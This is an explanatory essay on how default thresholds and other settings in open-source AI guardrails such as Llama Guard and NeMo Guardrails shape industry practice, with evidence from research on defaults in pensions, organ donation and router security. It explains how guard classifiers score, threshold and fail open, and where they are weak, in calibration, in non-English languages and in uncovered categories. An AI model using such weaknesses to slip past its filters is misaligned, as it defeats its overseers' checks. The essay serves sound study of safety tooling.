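# How default settings in open-source safety tools shape industry norms for AI risk

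## What does a default setting in a safety tool decide?

Open-source safety tools are programs that filter, test or audit AI systems and whose code anyone may read, run and change. Companies that build products on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, use them to avoid writing such checks from scratch. Many of the tools' settings have a default, which is the value a tool uses when its user sets none. Most defaults, such as the format of a log file, matter to hardly anyone outside the engineering team, but some matter more. If a filter blocks every message that scores above 0.5 by default, the people who chose that number have decided how much harmful material gets through, and how many harmless messages are blocked, in every product whose developers don't change it.

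*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) maps the available tools, following a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University hosted in San Francisco. One kind of tool, the safety classifier, is a model that scores each input for whether it belongs to a category, such as "harmful". Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, which engineers call guard models because they are language models. A guardrail is software that checks an AI model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Guardrail libraries let a developer combine several checks around one model; *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes two, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI. Test suites such as HarmBench send a model hostile prompts and count how often it complies. Fairness toolkits compare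 a model's results across groups of people, and a developer may then apply a minimum ratio between the groups' results, below which the model counts as unfair.

The kinds overlap in practice. One benchmark on the map, from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses Llama Guard classifiers to evaluate the models it tests, so the same classifier can both filter a product's traffic and grade its safety.

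### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot behind NeMo Guardrails, and a customer asks, "How do people get card details out of someone over the phone?" The customer may be worried about fraud or planning it. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the library sits between the bank's application and the language model, so the question reaches the guardrail before the model.

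The guardrail hands the text to a classifier, say Llama Guard. That model writes a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and in the second case adds codes for the categories of harm. To get a number out of it, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for the model, developers take the probability of the first word-fragment of the verdict as the "unsafe" score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, spell out the usual arithmetic. The model assigns a raw value to each of the two labels, u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and the score is

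e^u / (e^u + e^s).

If u exceeds s by half a point, the score comes out at about 0.62.

The next setting is the threshold, the score at which a tool changes its verdict, for example from allow to block. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail blocks the bank customer's question. In the set-up that NVIDIA's *Guardrails Architecture* describes, the customer gets a refusal at once and the main model never receives the question. With a threshold of 0.7, the same question passes, the model writes an answer, and a second check scores that answer before the customer sees it. Some guards intervene earlier, while the model is still writing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduces ResponseGuard, which rescores an answer after each sentence and stops it once the score reaches the threshold.

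Developers may use a threshold without ever seeing or setting a number. If their software reads only the label that Llama Guard writes, and the model writes whichever label is more likely, the threshold is 0.5. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, points out that every selective system has a threshold somewhere, even if it is implicit in a prompt or a business rule. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes commercial filters such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails as computing a risk score and comparing it with a preset threshold.

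### Why a threshold is a judgement about risk

A filter can make two kinds of error: blocking something harmless or missing something harmful. Engineers track the first with the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the tool flags, and the second with the detection rate, the share of harmful items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either, and raising it has the opposite effect. Unless the classifier separates the two groups perfectly, somebody has to decide how many harmless items the tool may block for each harmful one it catches.

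Decision theory gives an exact rule. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, C_FP the cost of a wrong block and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the message does damage only if it was harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through does damage only if it was harmful, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is the better choice when

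(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and solving for p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard reference and also covers the case where correct decisions have costs. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so it is enough to say how many times worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Anyone who knows the threshold can also use the formula to work out the cost ratio for which that threshold would be right.

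| Threshold | Cost of a miss, if a wrong block costs 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |

A threshold of 0.5 therefore treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. That may suit a filter for mild profanity, but it is hard to defend for one that looks for signs of suicide risk. A deployer who thinks a miss there is nine times as bad as a false alarm should block or escalate at 0.1. The filter will then often act on messages that are probably fine, such as one with a 15% chance of being harmful. Elkan gives the parallel of a card company that refuses a large transaction although it is most likely legitimate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same trade-off to the decision of whether to deploy a model at all.

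Elkan also observes that standard learning algorithms, built to maximise accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. A product can therefore use that threshold without anyone having compared the costs. Even people who do compare them can make mistakes. A worked example from scikit-learn, an open-source machine-learning library, sets the costs at 1 and 5, cites Elkan's formula and arrives at a threshold of 1/5, although the formula gives 1/6. The difference is small, but people can copy the example.

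Setting one threshold for a whole tool also assumes that every miss is equally serious. Users of OpenGuardrails, an open-source guardrail with adjustable sensitivity, seem to disagree. Its chief executive, Thomas Wang, says in Help Net Security's *OpenGuardrails* that deployments begin with a week on default sensitivity, checking only high-risk categories, after which departments adjust their own thresholds. A company offering mental health counselling to young people needed very high sensitivity to self-harm, while another that handled customer complaints wanted only the most severe insults flagged. Wang is describing his own product's customers, who may be more attentive than most, but the example shows that reasonable settings for the same tool can differ widely.

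### What the rule needs from the scores

The derivation treated p as a real probability, so it works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of items scored 0.7 are harmful. Many guard models are poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested nine open ones on twelve public benchmarks. They grouped predictions by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 14.4 percentage points for WildGuard, the best model for user prompts, and 11.4 for MD-Judge, the best for model answers. A gap above 10 usually counts as poor. Several models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. On prompts written to evade safeguards, WildGuard still classified well, but its calibration gap rose to 34.9 points.

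Newer guards do somewhat better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report a gap of 8.75 points for their LLaDA-Guard, compared with 13.84 for the widely tested Qwen3Guard.

Poor calibration makes it harder to tell what a threshold means. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) call 0.5 the "naive" threshold and report that ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B had their best F1 at a threshold near 0.1. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. A deployer who moved to 0.1 for this reason would mostly be adjusting to the distribution of those two models' scores and to the way F1 is calculated. The move would not show that the deployer considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrong block.

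There is a second complication, which I think people overlook more easily because it survives perfect calibration on a test set.

Elkan proves that the probability of harm that a score represents depends on how common harm is in the traffic. Suppose a guard's scores are exact on a test set where half the messages are harmful, and the guard is then used in a product where 1% are. If harmful and harmless messages otherwise look as they did in the test, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 1% chance of harm, and 0.9 to about 8%. Blocking at 0.5 then makes sense only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a wrong block. The even split is realistic. Lek and colleagues trained their guard on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and their decision rule explicitly assumes that both classes are equally common. So a threshold that looks neutral in the settings file can be very cautious in use, and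 a deployer can find this out only by checking scores against a sample of the product's own traffic.

### What else a default can fix

Other settings determine what the classifier looks for before any threshold is applied to its score. Llama Guard 3 sorts harm into 14 categories from an MLCommons list, ranging from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters. A stricter threshold won't help a deployer catch problems outside these categories, such as a bank's chatbot discussing subjects other than banking.

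Language coverage works the same way. The Mozilla.ai documentation page *Llama Guard* lists eight languages for version 3: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. François and colleagues found that existing content filters mainly serve English-language chatbots. Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 safeguards and found that, on general safety topics, their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones was on average 5.7 points out of 100 lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English, with the worst results in Tamil and Burmese. Their measure averages over all thresholds, so changing the threshold does not recover the loss.

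A default can also determine whether a check runs at all. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes a section of the NeMo Guardrails settings file that defines which checks are active at five points: the user's input, retrieved documents, the dialogue, the actions a model takes, and its output. If a developer switches on only the input check, the tool will not catch a harmful answer to an innocent question.

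A default setting also decides what happens when the safety check fails, for example because a classifier crashes or takes so long that the application times out. The tool can either let traffic through, which is called failing open, or block it, which is called failing closed. The threshold has no effect until the fault is fixed, since a guardrail that has failed open detects nothing.

### When a default becomes a standard or a norm

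Reading a tool's code is enough to establish what a default is, but finding out how many people use that value requires evidence from deployments. An inherited threshold is one that is in force because it came with the tool, not because the deployer chose it.

A de facto standard is a practice that most of an industry follows although no authority adopted it. Showing that 0.5 had become one would require configurations from many products, built on tools from unrelated maintainers, with most of them at or near 0.5. Download counts would not be enough, because they don't measure which settings are in use. Tasawong and colleagues call a fixed 0.5 common practice, citing the papers behind Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. This is good evidence that researchers follow the convention, but weak evidence that companies do.

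A formal standard is easier to recognise because a body with a procedure for adopting standards has published it, and the text contains the number or a method for choosing it.

A practice is a norm only if engineers, auditors or customers expect one another to follow it and think a departure needs an excuse. Nine in ten deployers could run the same threshold without any norm existing, simply because none of them had opened the settings file. Better evidence of a norm would be an auditor who objects to an unusual value, a contract that requires the usual one, or deployers who restore the old value after an update changes it.

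Grimmelmann (2005) argues in *Regulation by Software* that software constrains people in its own way, alongside law, social norms, markets and physical architecture, because a program applies its rule automatically and prevents an act instead of punishing it afterwards. When a filter blocks a message from the bank's customer, the customer gets no answer, even if they don't share any norm about thresholds or know that one exists.

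### The parties between a dataset and a product

Several parties contribute to a default before it reaches a product. Dataset creators first decide which examples count as harmful, which can be contentious. Some of Tasawong and colleagues' annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others considered it unsafe, and the team created a "sensitive" label for such cases. Because existing guards recognise only two labels, the team then counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. Groups that write harm taxonomies, such as MLCommons, supply the categories. Model makers train a classifier on these materials, often using other people's data. Lek and colleagues, for example, used two existing datasets, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0.

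Maintainers, the people or organisations that decide what goes into an open-source project, then build the classifier into a library and fill in the settings, and distributors pass it on. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to use NVIDIA's open-source project inside Red Hat's platform, and NVIDIA hosts Meta's Llama Guard 4 with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a description of a longer chain, in which NVIDIA took Meta's Llama Guard, trained it further on its own Aegis dataset, and put the result and a list of blocked words in front of its Cosmos models.

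The deployer, the organisation that runs a product that uses the tool, is the last party in the chain. François and colleagues call the developers of AI systems "often the final link" in turning safety policy into practice, and argue that acceptable risk depends on the use, since the harms that are tolerable in education are very different from those in health care. The deployer is usually the first party to know how the tool will be used, and so the first that could assign values to C_FP and C_FN, but the threshold has already been set by then.

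## Why do people keep the settings they are given?

A deployer can usually change an inherited threshold by editing one line of a settings file. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists and economists have studied why people so often keep defaults, but mostly in pension plans, donor registers and purchases, and seldom in software.

Researchers measure the default effect by comparing two groups. One group gets a form on which an option applies unless they refuse it (opt-out), and the other gets a form on which it applies only if they ask for it (opt-in). The effect is the difference between the shares that end up with the option. The share of people who keep a default can be larger than the effect, because some of them would have chosen that setting anyway. Suppose 80% of deployers ran a guardrail at its default threshold of 0.5, but 60% would have chosen 0.5 if no value had been filled in.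 The default would then account for only 20 percentage points.

### Three reasons to leave a setting alone

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) groups the explanations into three channels. Ease means keeping the default takes less effort than choosing something else. Endorsement means people read the default as advice from whoever set it. Endowment means they treat the default as something they already have and judge every alternative by what they would lose.

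People cite both ease and endorsement as reasons for keeping a default. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, cites a survey of employees who had stayed with a default pension plan. About 38% said they had never got around to choosing, 28% that they lacked information about the options, 20% that they thought their employer endorsed the default, and 19% that they hadn't known they could leave it.

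The channels lead to different predictions about the developer who adds a guardrail library to the bank's chatbot. Changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 takes seconds, but finding out whether 0.3 is better means collecting real messages, labelling them and running the classifier on them. If people keep the default because it is easier, more deployers would move away from 0.5 if the maintainer shipped a good tuning script, even if nobody's opinion of 0.5 had changed.

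When a default works through endorsement, the developer assumes that the maintainers tested several values and picked the best. Developers should then be more likely to keep a value that comes from a well-known company, and less likely to keep one labeled a placeholder in the documentation. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever designed the choice. Software makers often strengthen the impression of endorsement. Willis mentions products that label the default "recommended", and a Firefox message warning people who opened the browser's advanced settings that changes might void their warranty.

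The endowment effect should strengthen over time. On the day of installation, the developer has no attachment to the default threshold of 0.5. After a year, the team knows roughly how many complaints that threshold produces, and will see a lower one as bringing more complaints and a higher one as bringing more misses. Willis describes a related bias, in which people blame themselves more for a bad outcome when they changed something than when they left it alone. This bias could be strong in a software team, where the records show who changed the threshold but nobody in the company chose the original.

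Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how strongly each study in their collection was likely to trigger each channel. Studies with more endorsement or more endowment had larger effects, although the endowment result weakened under a different statistical method. Ease made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to leave the default, so effort may still matter. Governments do vary this. Chile first asked people who refused to be organ donors to tick a box, and later asked them for a notarised statement.

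### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 participants, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice. On average, the opt-out and opt-in groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.83). The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ within the groups. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

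The results varied widely. The default produced a statistically significant increase in uptake in 46 datasets, no significant change in ten, and a significant decrease in two. Sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation, and most of the rest remained after the team controlled for the type of choice and the three channels. The average effect is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of any particular default.

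Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller effects on environmental choices. The team suspects this is because people hold environmental views more strongly. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the team's account for general readers in Behavioral Scientist, contrasts this with search engines, which few people care deeply about. It notes that Google paid Mozilla and Apple billions of dollars in a year to be the default. A developer with no opinion on whether a threshold should be 0.5 or 0.4 seems closer to the search user.

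Journals may favour studies that find an effect, which would make the average of published results too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this by looking for gaps in the spread of results where missing studies would be expected. Their method suggested that eight studies with large effects were missing, and filling them in raised the average to 0.80. They advised caution because such checks can mislead when results vary this much.

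Later work on nudges in general has been far less favourable. A nudge changes how options are presented without changing the options or the financial incentives, and defaults are one kind. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) reviews the dispute, which began when Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of selective publication, and the average fell to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the category where defaults would most naturally belong, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided.

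Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, corrected the data in three other ways and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They name defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but they cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent support.

Trials by nudge units, teams that test such measures for public bodies, avoid this problem because researchers can obtain every trial, published or not. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 trials from two large American units with trials in academic journals. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points in the units and 8.7 in the journals, and they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. However, their main analysis excludes trials that changed a default, so the lower figure can't be assumed to apply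 to defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) estimates the effect of defaults separately at 0.58, but from only 14 observations and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults probably have a real effect on average, and 0.68 probably overstates it, but the pooled studies don't show by how much.

### Retirement saving, followed for years

Pension records are better evidence in one respect, because they cover whole workforces and follow the same people over time. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which staff pay part of their salary, and often add a matching contribution. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs new staff up at a default saving rate unless they object.

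*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) examined three large firms that had adopted automatic enrollment in 401(k) retirement plans. More than 85% of employees took part. At first, about 80% of participants accepted both the default contribution rate of 2% or 3% and the default investment fund, and half still had both after three years.

More people saved, but the low rate and the cautious fund limited how much they accumulated, so average wealth changed little. People who would otherwise have saved little or nothing clearly gained. A guardrail default could plausibly work the same way. It would protect users of products whose developers would never have set a threshold, but a team that would have worked out a stricter one might settle for the number supplied.

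*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same economists, measured the long-run effect at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (yearly increases in the saving rate unless the employee objects), or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income and automatic escalation by 0.2%. The average gain across all nine firms was also 0.6%. Extrapolating from first-year contributions, and assuming the high acceptance of escalation reported in earlier research, would have given 2.6%.

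They give four reasons for the shrinkage. Employees hired under the old rules raised their own saving rates and closed much of the gap. Many employees refused escalation; across 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third. Others left before they fully owned their employer's matching contributions, and departing staff cashed out 42% of their balances. The losses on leaving are specific to pensions, but people could catch up on their own or refuse increases under any default.

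A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that retirement plan participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 55% in the second month to about 80% by the twentieth. Among workers hired under a default contribution rate of 6%, participation had reached about 95% by the second month.

Changing jobs undoes some of the progress, since a worker who moves between firms with automatic escalation starts again at the lowest contribution rate. Similarly, a software team that begins a new project gets the library's defaults again, whatever it learned on the last one, unless someone copies the old settings across.

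Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found a similar fading in data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrolment raised participation and contributions at 12 months, but by 36 months these gains had shrunk and average savings had risen only modestly. Savings did become much more equal.

Choukhmane also estimated that people behave as if changing a setting costs them about $250, compared with thousands of dollars in earlier studies. Choukhmane's estimate is lower because people who don't contribute now can contribute more later. If waiting meant a permanent loss, only a very high cost of acting could explain why so many people wait.

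The same reasoning is more troubling for safety settings. Labelling a test set could easily cost a deployer more than $250 in staff time, and a better threshold next year won't help people who have already received harmful answers.

A default can matter even when most people reject it. In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter studied Germany's introduction of automatic enrolment in the public pension system for low-income employees. Participation rose by 23 percentage points, even though most of the employees opted out. The effect was stronger among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled. So a survey showing that most deployers had changed a default threshold would not prove that the default had no influence.

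People who keep a default may also differ from those who change it. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes an employer that matched only contributions above 12%, so 12% was a poor rate to stay at. Employees who stayed there earned about a third less than their saving rate would have suggested, perhaps because people on low incomes find active decisions harder. If deployers resemble these employees, small companies without safety staff would be the most likely to keep a threshold that suits them badly.

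### Organ donation and the difference between a record and an outcome

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from organ donation, though it is easy to overinterpret. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes an online experiment that Johnson and Goldstein published in 2003. Participants imagined that they were moving to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the form made them donors unless they objected, 82% ended up as donors, compared with 42% when they had to sign up. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate.

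Of the 40-point difference between the two defaults, 37 points came from making non-donation the default, which lowered the donation rate compared with a free choice. Making donation the default raised it by only three points. A default changes little when it matches what most people would choose anyway, but it can change a great deal when it doesn't. To find out whether a guardrail's default threshold matches what most deployers would choose, someone would have to ask a group of them to set a threshold with no default.

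The difference between countries looks even more dramatic. Jachimowicz and colleagues note that organ donor sign-up rates are in the high nineties in opt-out countries, far above those in opt-in countries. But these rates measure recorded status, and opt-out countries count people as willing even if they have never thought about donation. For a transplant to happen, the person must also die in circumstances that leave the organs usable, a hospital must be able to recover them and, in many countries, relatives must agree. White and colleagues cite 2018 research by Parsons that found that introducing a donation default did not increase donation. One finding can't show that opt-out laws never increase donation, but a near-universal consent rate is weak evidence that they do.

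If a maintainer lowers a classifier's default threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the setting changes for every deployer who accepts the new default, but that doesn't show that fewer people are harmed. The effect on harm depends on how many harmful messages the classifier scores between 0.3 and 0.5, and on what happens after the tool flags them.

White and colleagues' own experiments examined how the effect of defaults varies with decision time. In the first, 122 online workers received a ten-cent bonus. Half were told that the bonus would go to a children's cancer charity unless they clicked a smiley face, and the other half were told that they would keep it unless they clicked. Later experiments limited how long people had to decide, sometimes to two seconds. Defaults had a larger effect when people were hurried, and little or no effect when they had more time. Two earlier studies had found that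 time made no difference, but White and colleagues argue that neither tested truly short decisions.

Defaults can backfire. In one reported case, 52% of parents accepted a vaccine against human papillomavirus for their sons when vaccination was the default, and 75% accepted when it was not.

Developers have more than two seconds to pick a threshold, so these results suggest a weaker effect for those who take time to consider it. They provide little evidence about developers who never consider it because a release is due.

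### When defaults fail to stick

Willis identifies four conditions under which a default set by law is likely to fail:

- A motivated firm opposes the default.
- That firm has access to the people who are choosing.
- Those people find the decision confusing.
- They are unsure what they want.

The main example is bank overdrafts in the United States. Before 2010, most banks let customers overdraw with a debit card or at a cash machine, and charged a fee for it. A typical debit card overdraft was about $20 and a typical fee was $27, which amounts to a yearly interest rate above 7,000% if the customer repays within a week. A new rule then barred banks from charging these fees unless the customer had asked for overdraft coverage. The regulators cited the research on pension defaults and expected most people to keep the new default of no coverage.

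Banks had earned an estimated $20 billion from such fees in 2009, and many tried to move customers off the default. They telephoned people who often overdrew, put the question on cash machine screens, and made new customers tick yes or no, so that they could no longer keep the default by doing nothing. Some advertisements urged customers not to "lose" their protection, using the endowment effect, people's reluctance to give up what they feel they already have, against the default.

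By the end of 2010, customers at a group of large banks had left the default on 15% of all accounts, but the rate was 45% among the heaviest overdraft users, the people the regulators most wanted to protect. Community banks that offered coverage reported that customers had left the default on 60% of all accounts. In one survey, almost half of the customers who had left said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

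Willis acknowledges that confusion and uncertain preferences also help defaults stick. They leave people open to influence, so people keep the default if nobody pushes them to change it. For example, a similar rule covered credit card fees for exceeding a credit limit, but the law also restricted the size of those fees, and most card companies decided that persuading customers to leave the default wasn't worth the expense.

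Opposition to a default guardrail threshold would probably come from inside the deployer. Staff responsible for customer satisfaction have a reason to dislike false positives and can speak to the developer any day, and the developer may find the classifier's scores as confusing as customers found overdraft terms. The pressure would also mostly push toward a looser filter, because customers complain when a harmless question is blocked, while a harmful answer that gets through may go unnoticed. If so, a cautious default would be less likely to last than a permissive one. This is an inference from banking, and configuration records from real products could prove it wrong.

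### What does not carry over to developers

Most people in these studies were consumers or employees making choices about their own affairs, whereas developers choose at work and on behalf of others. Colleagues may review a developer's settings, customers may complain about them, and an auditor may ask for reasons. This scrutiny could prompt a team to examine a default value it would otherwise have ignored, or it could make the default the safest value to defend. Consumer research can't show which is more common. System administrators are a better guide because they work under similar scrutiny.

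Expertise may weaken defaults too. Willis argues that bank staff probably have overdraft coverage on their own accounts only if they want it, and that the default rules of corporate law have little effect on companies with good lawyers. The evidence is mostly argument, but one figure in the article fits it. By default, shareholders can claim damages from directors who fail in their duty of care, but directors had got 99 of the 100 largest American companies to waive that right. Those directors knew exactly what they wanted, whereas a developer may be able to change any setting in the library without knowing which threshold suits a bank.

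Most of the studies also offered two options, whereas a threshold can take any value between 0 and 1. Willis cites an experiment in which people who rejected a default on a scale still chose values closer to it than they otherwise would have. A developer whose own estimate of the consequences would justify a threshold of 0.1 might therefore lower it only from 0.5 to 0.4 and consider the matter settled. Anyone counting inherited thresholds would record the 0.4 as an independent choice.

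Finally, a deployer who keeps a default threshold affects everyone who uses the product, whereas an employee who keeps a default saving rate mainly affects their own pension. The share of deployers who keep a default can therefore differ greatly from the share of users whose messages are checked against it. If a few very large companies tuned their thresholds and thousands of small ones did not, most deployers would use the default, but most users would have their messages checked against a tuned threshold.

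## What do security defaults show about administrators and developers?

Unlike most of the people in the pension and organ donation studies, system administrators and developers are paid to configure software, and a bad setting can make their employer lose money or data. If they also keep default settings, a developer will probably keep a default guardrail threshold too. Computer security offers unusually direct evidence because researchers can read some settings over the air or across the internet, without asking anyone what they did.

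### Wireless routers and de facto regulation

An early large study, first presented in 2005, examined how many people changed the factory settings on their home wireless routers. In the early 2000s, many routers ran without encryption, which let strangers nearby use the connection. Because the study looked at home users, it gives a baseline for administrators and developers.

The researchers used two datasets. One was WifiMaps.com, an online database with records of about 400,000 routers collected over four years. The other was their own survey of 1,996 routers in parts of three Chicago census tracts, which they chose because residents differed in income and education. Routers transmit information that identifies their manufacturer, so the researchers could list the factory settings for particular brands and models and check which routers still had them.

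Only half the owners of the most popular brand had changed any settings, although news reports and manuals urged them to change passwords, network names and encryption. When a manufacturer made the recommended behaviour the default, 96–99% of users followed it, compared with only 28–57% when users had to make the change themselves on expert advice.

The researchers concluded that defaults act as de facto regulation, governing what people do much as a rule would, although no authority adopted them. Even when security is left to individuals, the manufacturer decides for anyone who can't or won't change the setting. Unlike the programs that Grimmelmann described, which leave people no choice, routers let their owners change the setting, but many owners didn't.

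The two ranges imply a default effect of between 39 and 71 percentage points, well above the average of 27 that Jachimowicz and colleagues found across many kinds of choice. Some of the gap may have other causes, because nobody assigned routers to households at random. People who cared about security may have bought brands that came with it switched on.

The study's claim about who is affected is weaker. Its published summary describes defaults as regulation "for the poor and poorly educated" but calls the data on income and education inconclusive.

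Hottell, Carter and Deniszczuk (2006), in *Predictors of Home-Based Wireless Security*, tested whether the share of secure routers in a small American college town rose with residents' education, their income or the density of housing. They drove through 62 neighbourhoods with laptops for a total of 12 hours and counted a router as secure if it used any form of encryption. After removing businesses, duplicates and neighbourhoods with very few routers, they had 2,443 routers in 59 neighbourhoods. None of the three factors had a significant effect, and together they explained about 1% of the variation.

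The type of router mattered far more. Of 340 routers from the maker 2Wire, 97% used encryption, compared with 88% of 57 Linksys routers with a simplified set-up and 55% of the others. These differences come from easy set-up as well as defaults. 2Wire supplied a program that guided owners through securing the router, and securing the Linksys model took two button presses. For comparison, Hottell and colleagues cite a university awareness campaign, after which security rates among mostly student populations rose by 9%.

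Data from one town full of students can't settle whether income affects wireless security, and neighbourhood averages can hide differences between households. A later survey of two American communities found that wireless security correlated with race and ethnicity, a correlation that may reflect differences in education and income. The evidence that the product affects security is much stronger than the evidence that poverty does.

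The 2Wire result also shows how inferring behaviour from a scan can go wrong. The team noticed these routers because their owners had kept the factory network name. Someone who took that name as a sign of neglect would have classed 340 households as careless, although 330 of them had encryption switched on.

### Does technical training make a difference?

For *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (2025), Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues collected 392 survey responses in 2023, 321 to a Chinese questionnaire and 71 to an English one. About 61% of participants said they mostly accept default settings. The researchers also recorded whether participants had studied or worked in information technology (IT) and asked how they usually set up new equipment.

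| Answer | Chinese survey, IT | Chinese survey, no IT | English survey, IT | English survey, no IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't understand the terms, so accepts | 15% | 30% | 3% | 44% |
| Thinks the defaults are good enough | 11% | 12% | 16% | 31% |
| Wants to start quickly and may change them later | 33% | 15% | 35% | 11% |
| Reads the settings and adjusts them | 41% | 42% | 46% | 13% |

In the larger, Chinese survey, people with an IT background were no more likely than others to read and adjust the settings. Among those who accepted the defaults, people with an IT background were less often confused by the terms and more often wanted to get the equipment running and configure it later. In the English survey, people with an IT background were much more likely to adjust the settings, but that comparison is based on about 70 people, most of them from Hong Kong or Macao.

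The answers are self-reports about private equipment, and the survey spread through the researchers' contacts, so the exact percentages don't apply to software teams. The pattern in the reasons people gave seems more likely to apply. A developer adding a guardrail to the bank's chatbot usually understands what a threshold is, but may not have time to adjust it before the release and may never return to it afterward.

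Ye and colleagues also estimate that 91% of the router owners in their survey run with default settings. This estimate assumes that technicians leave the defaults in place whenever they install a router, which nobody checked. It also seems to conflict with their finding that 53% of participants in the Chinese survey and 70% in the English one had changed both the Wi-Fi password and the administrator password.

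Both findings can be true if people change the settings they are prompted for during set-up and leave the rest. Similarly, a developer who installs a guardrail library has to supply an account key before it works, but the library will run even if nobody looks at the threshold. An edited settings file therefore doesn't show that the deployer considered every value in it.

### Factory passwords and outdated encryption

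Manufacturers have long shipped routers with a simple administrator login, such as "admin" for both the name and the password. This lets owners and support staff get in without looking anything up, but attackers can guess the login or find it in public documents. Ye and colleagues illustrate the danger with Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices that attackers use to flood a target with traffic).

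Whether people change a factory password depends partly on who installs the device. Among participants who owned and configured their router themselves, 86% in the Chinese survey and 79% in the English one had changed the administrator password. Among those whose router was supplied by the internet provider and set up by a technician, only 40% and 30% had. Some of the unchanged passwords may have been strong, because manufacturers can give each unit its own, so these figures don't measure how many people were at risk.

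A customer may assume that the technician handled security, when the technician's job was to get the connection working. Software teams have the same problem when one group installs a guardrail and another owns the product, because each can reasonably believe that the other chose the threshold.

A supplier can also improve its default but leave existing users with the old one. *Not All ISPs Equally Secure Home Users* compared the wireless security of large British internet providers. BT, the biggest, had more access points using WEP, an encryption method that cryptographers had already broken, than most of its large competitors. Yet the routers it was then giving new customers had good security settings. The study attributes the differences between providers partly to their upgrade policies.

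BT's earlier choice still applied to the older customers. Similarly, a guardrail maintainer who picks a better threshold may not change anything for a deployer who copied the old number into a settings file years earlier.

### Software that companies run

Evidence about organisations comes mostly from companies that scan the internet. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release* (Hinton, 2026) reports that one of them, Censys, tracked four widely used business products for two and a half years and recorded which version each server ran. An installed version resembles a default because it stays in place until somebody changes it.

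Servers running moderately old versions were gradually replaced or upgraded. For example, the 2021 version of Telerik Report Server, which produces business reports, fell by 53 percentage points as a share of all exposed servers running the product. For all four products, the share running the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less.

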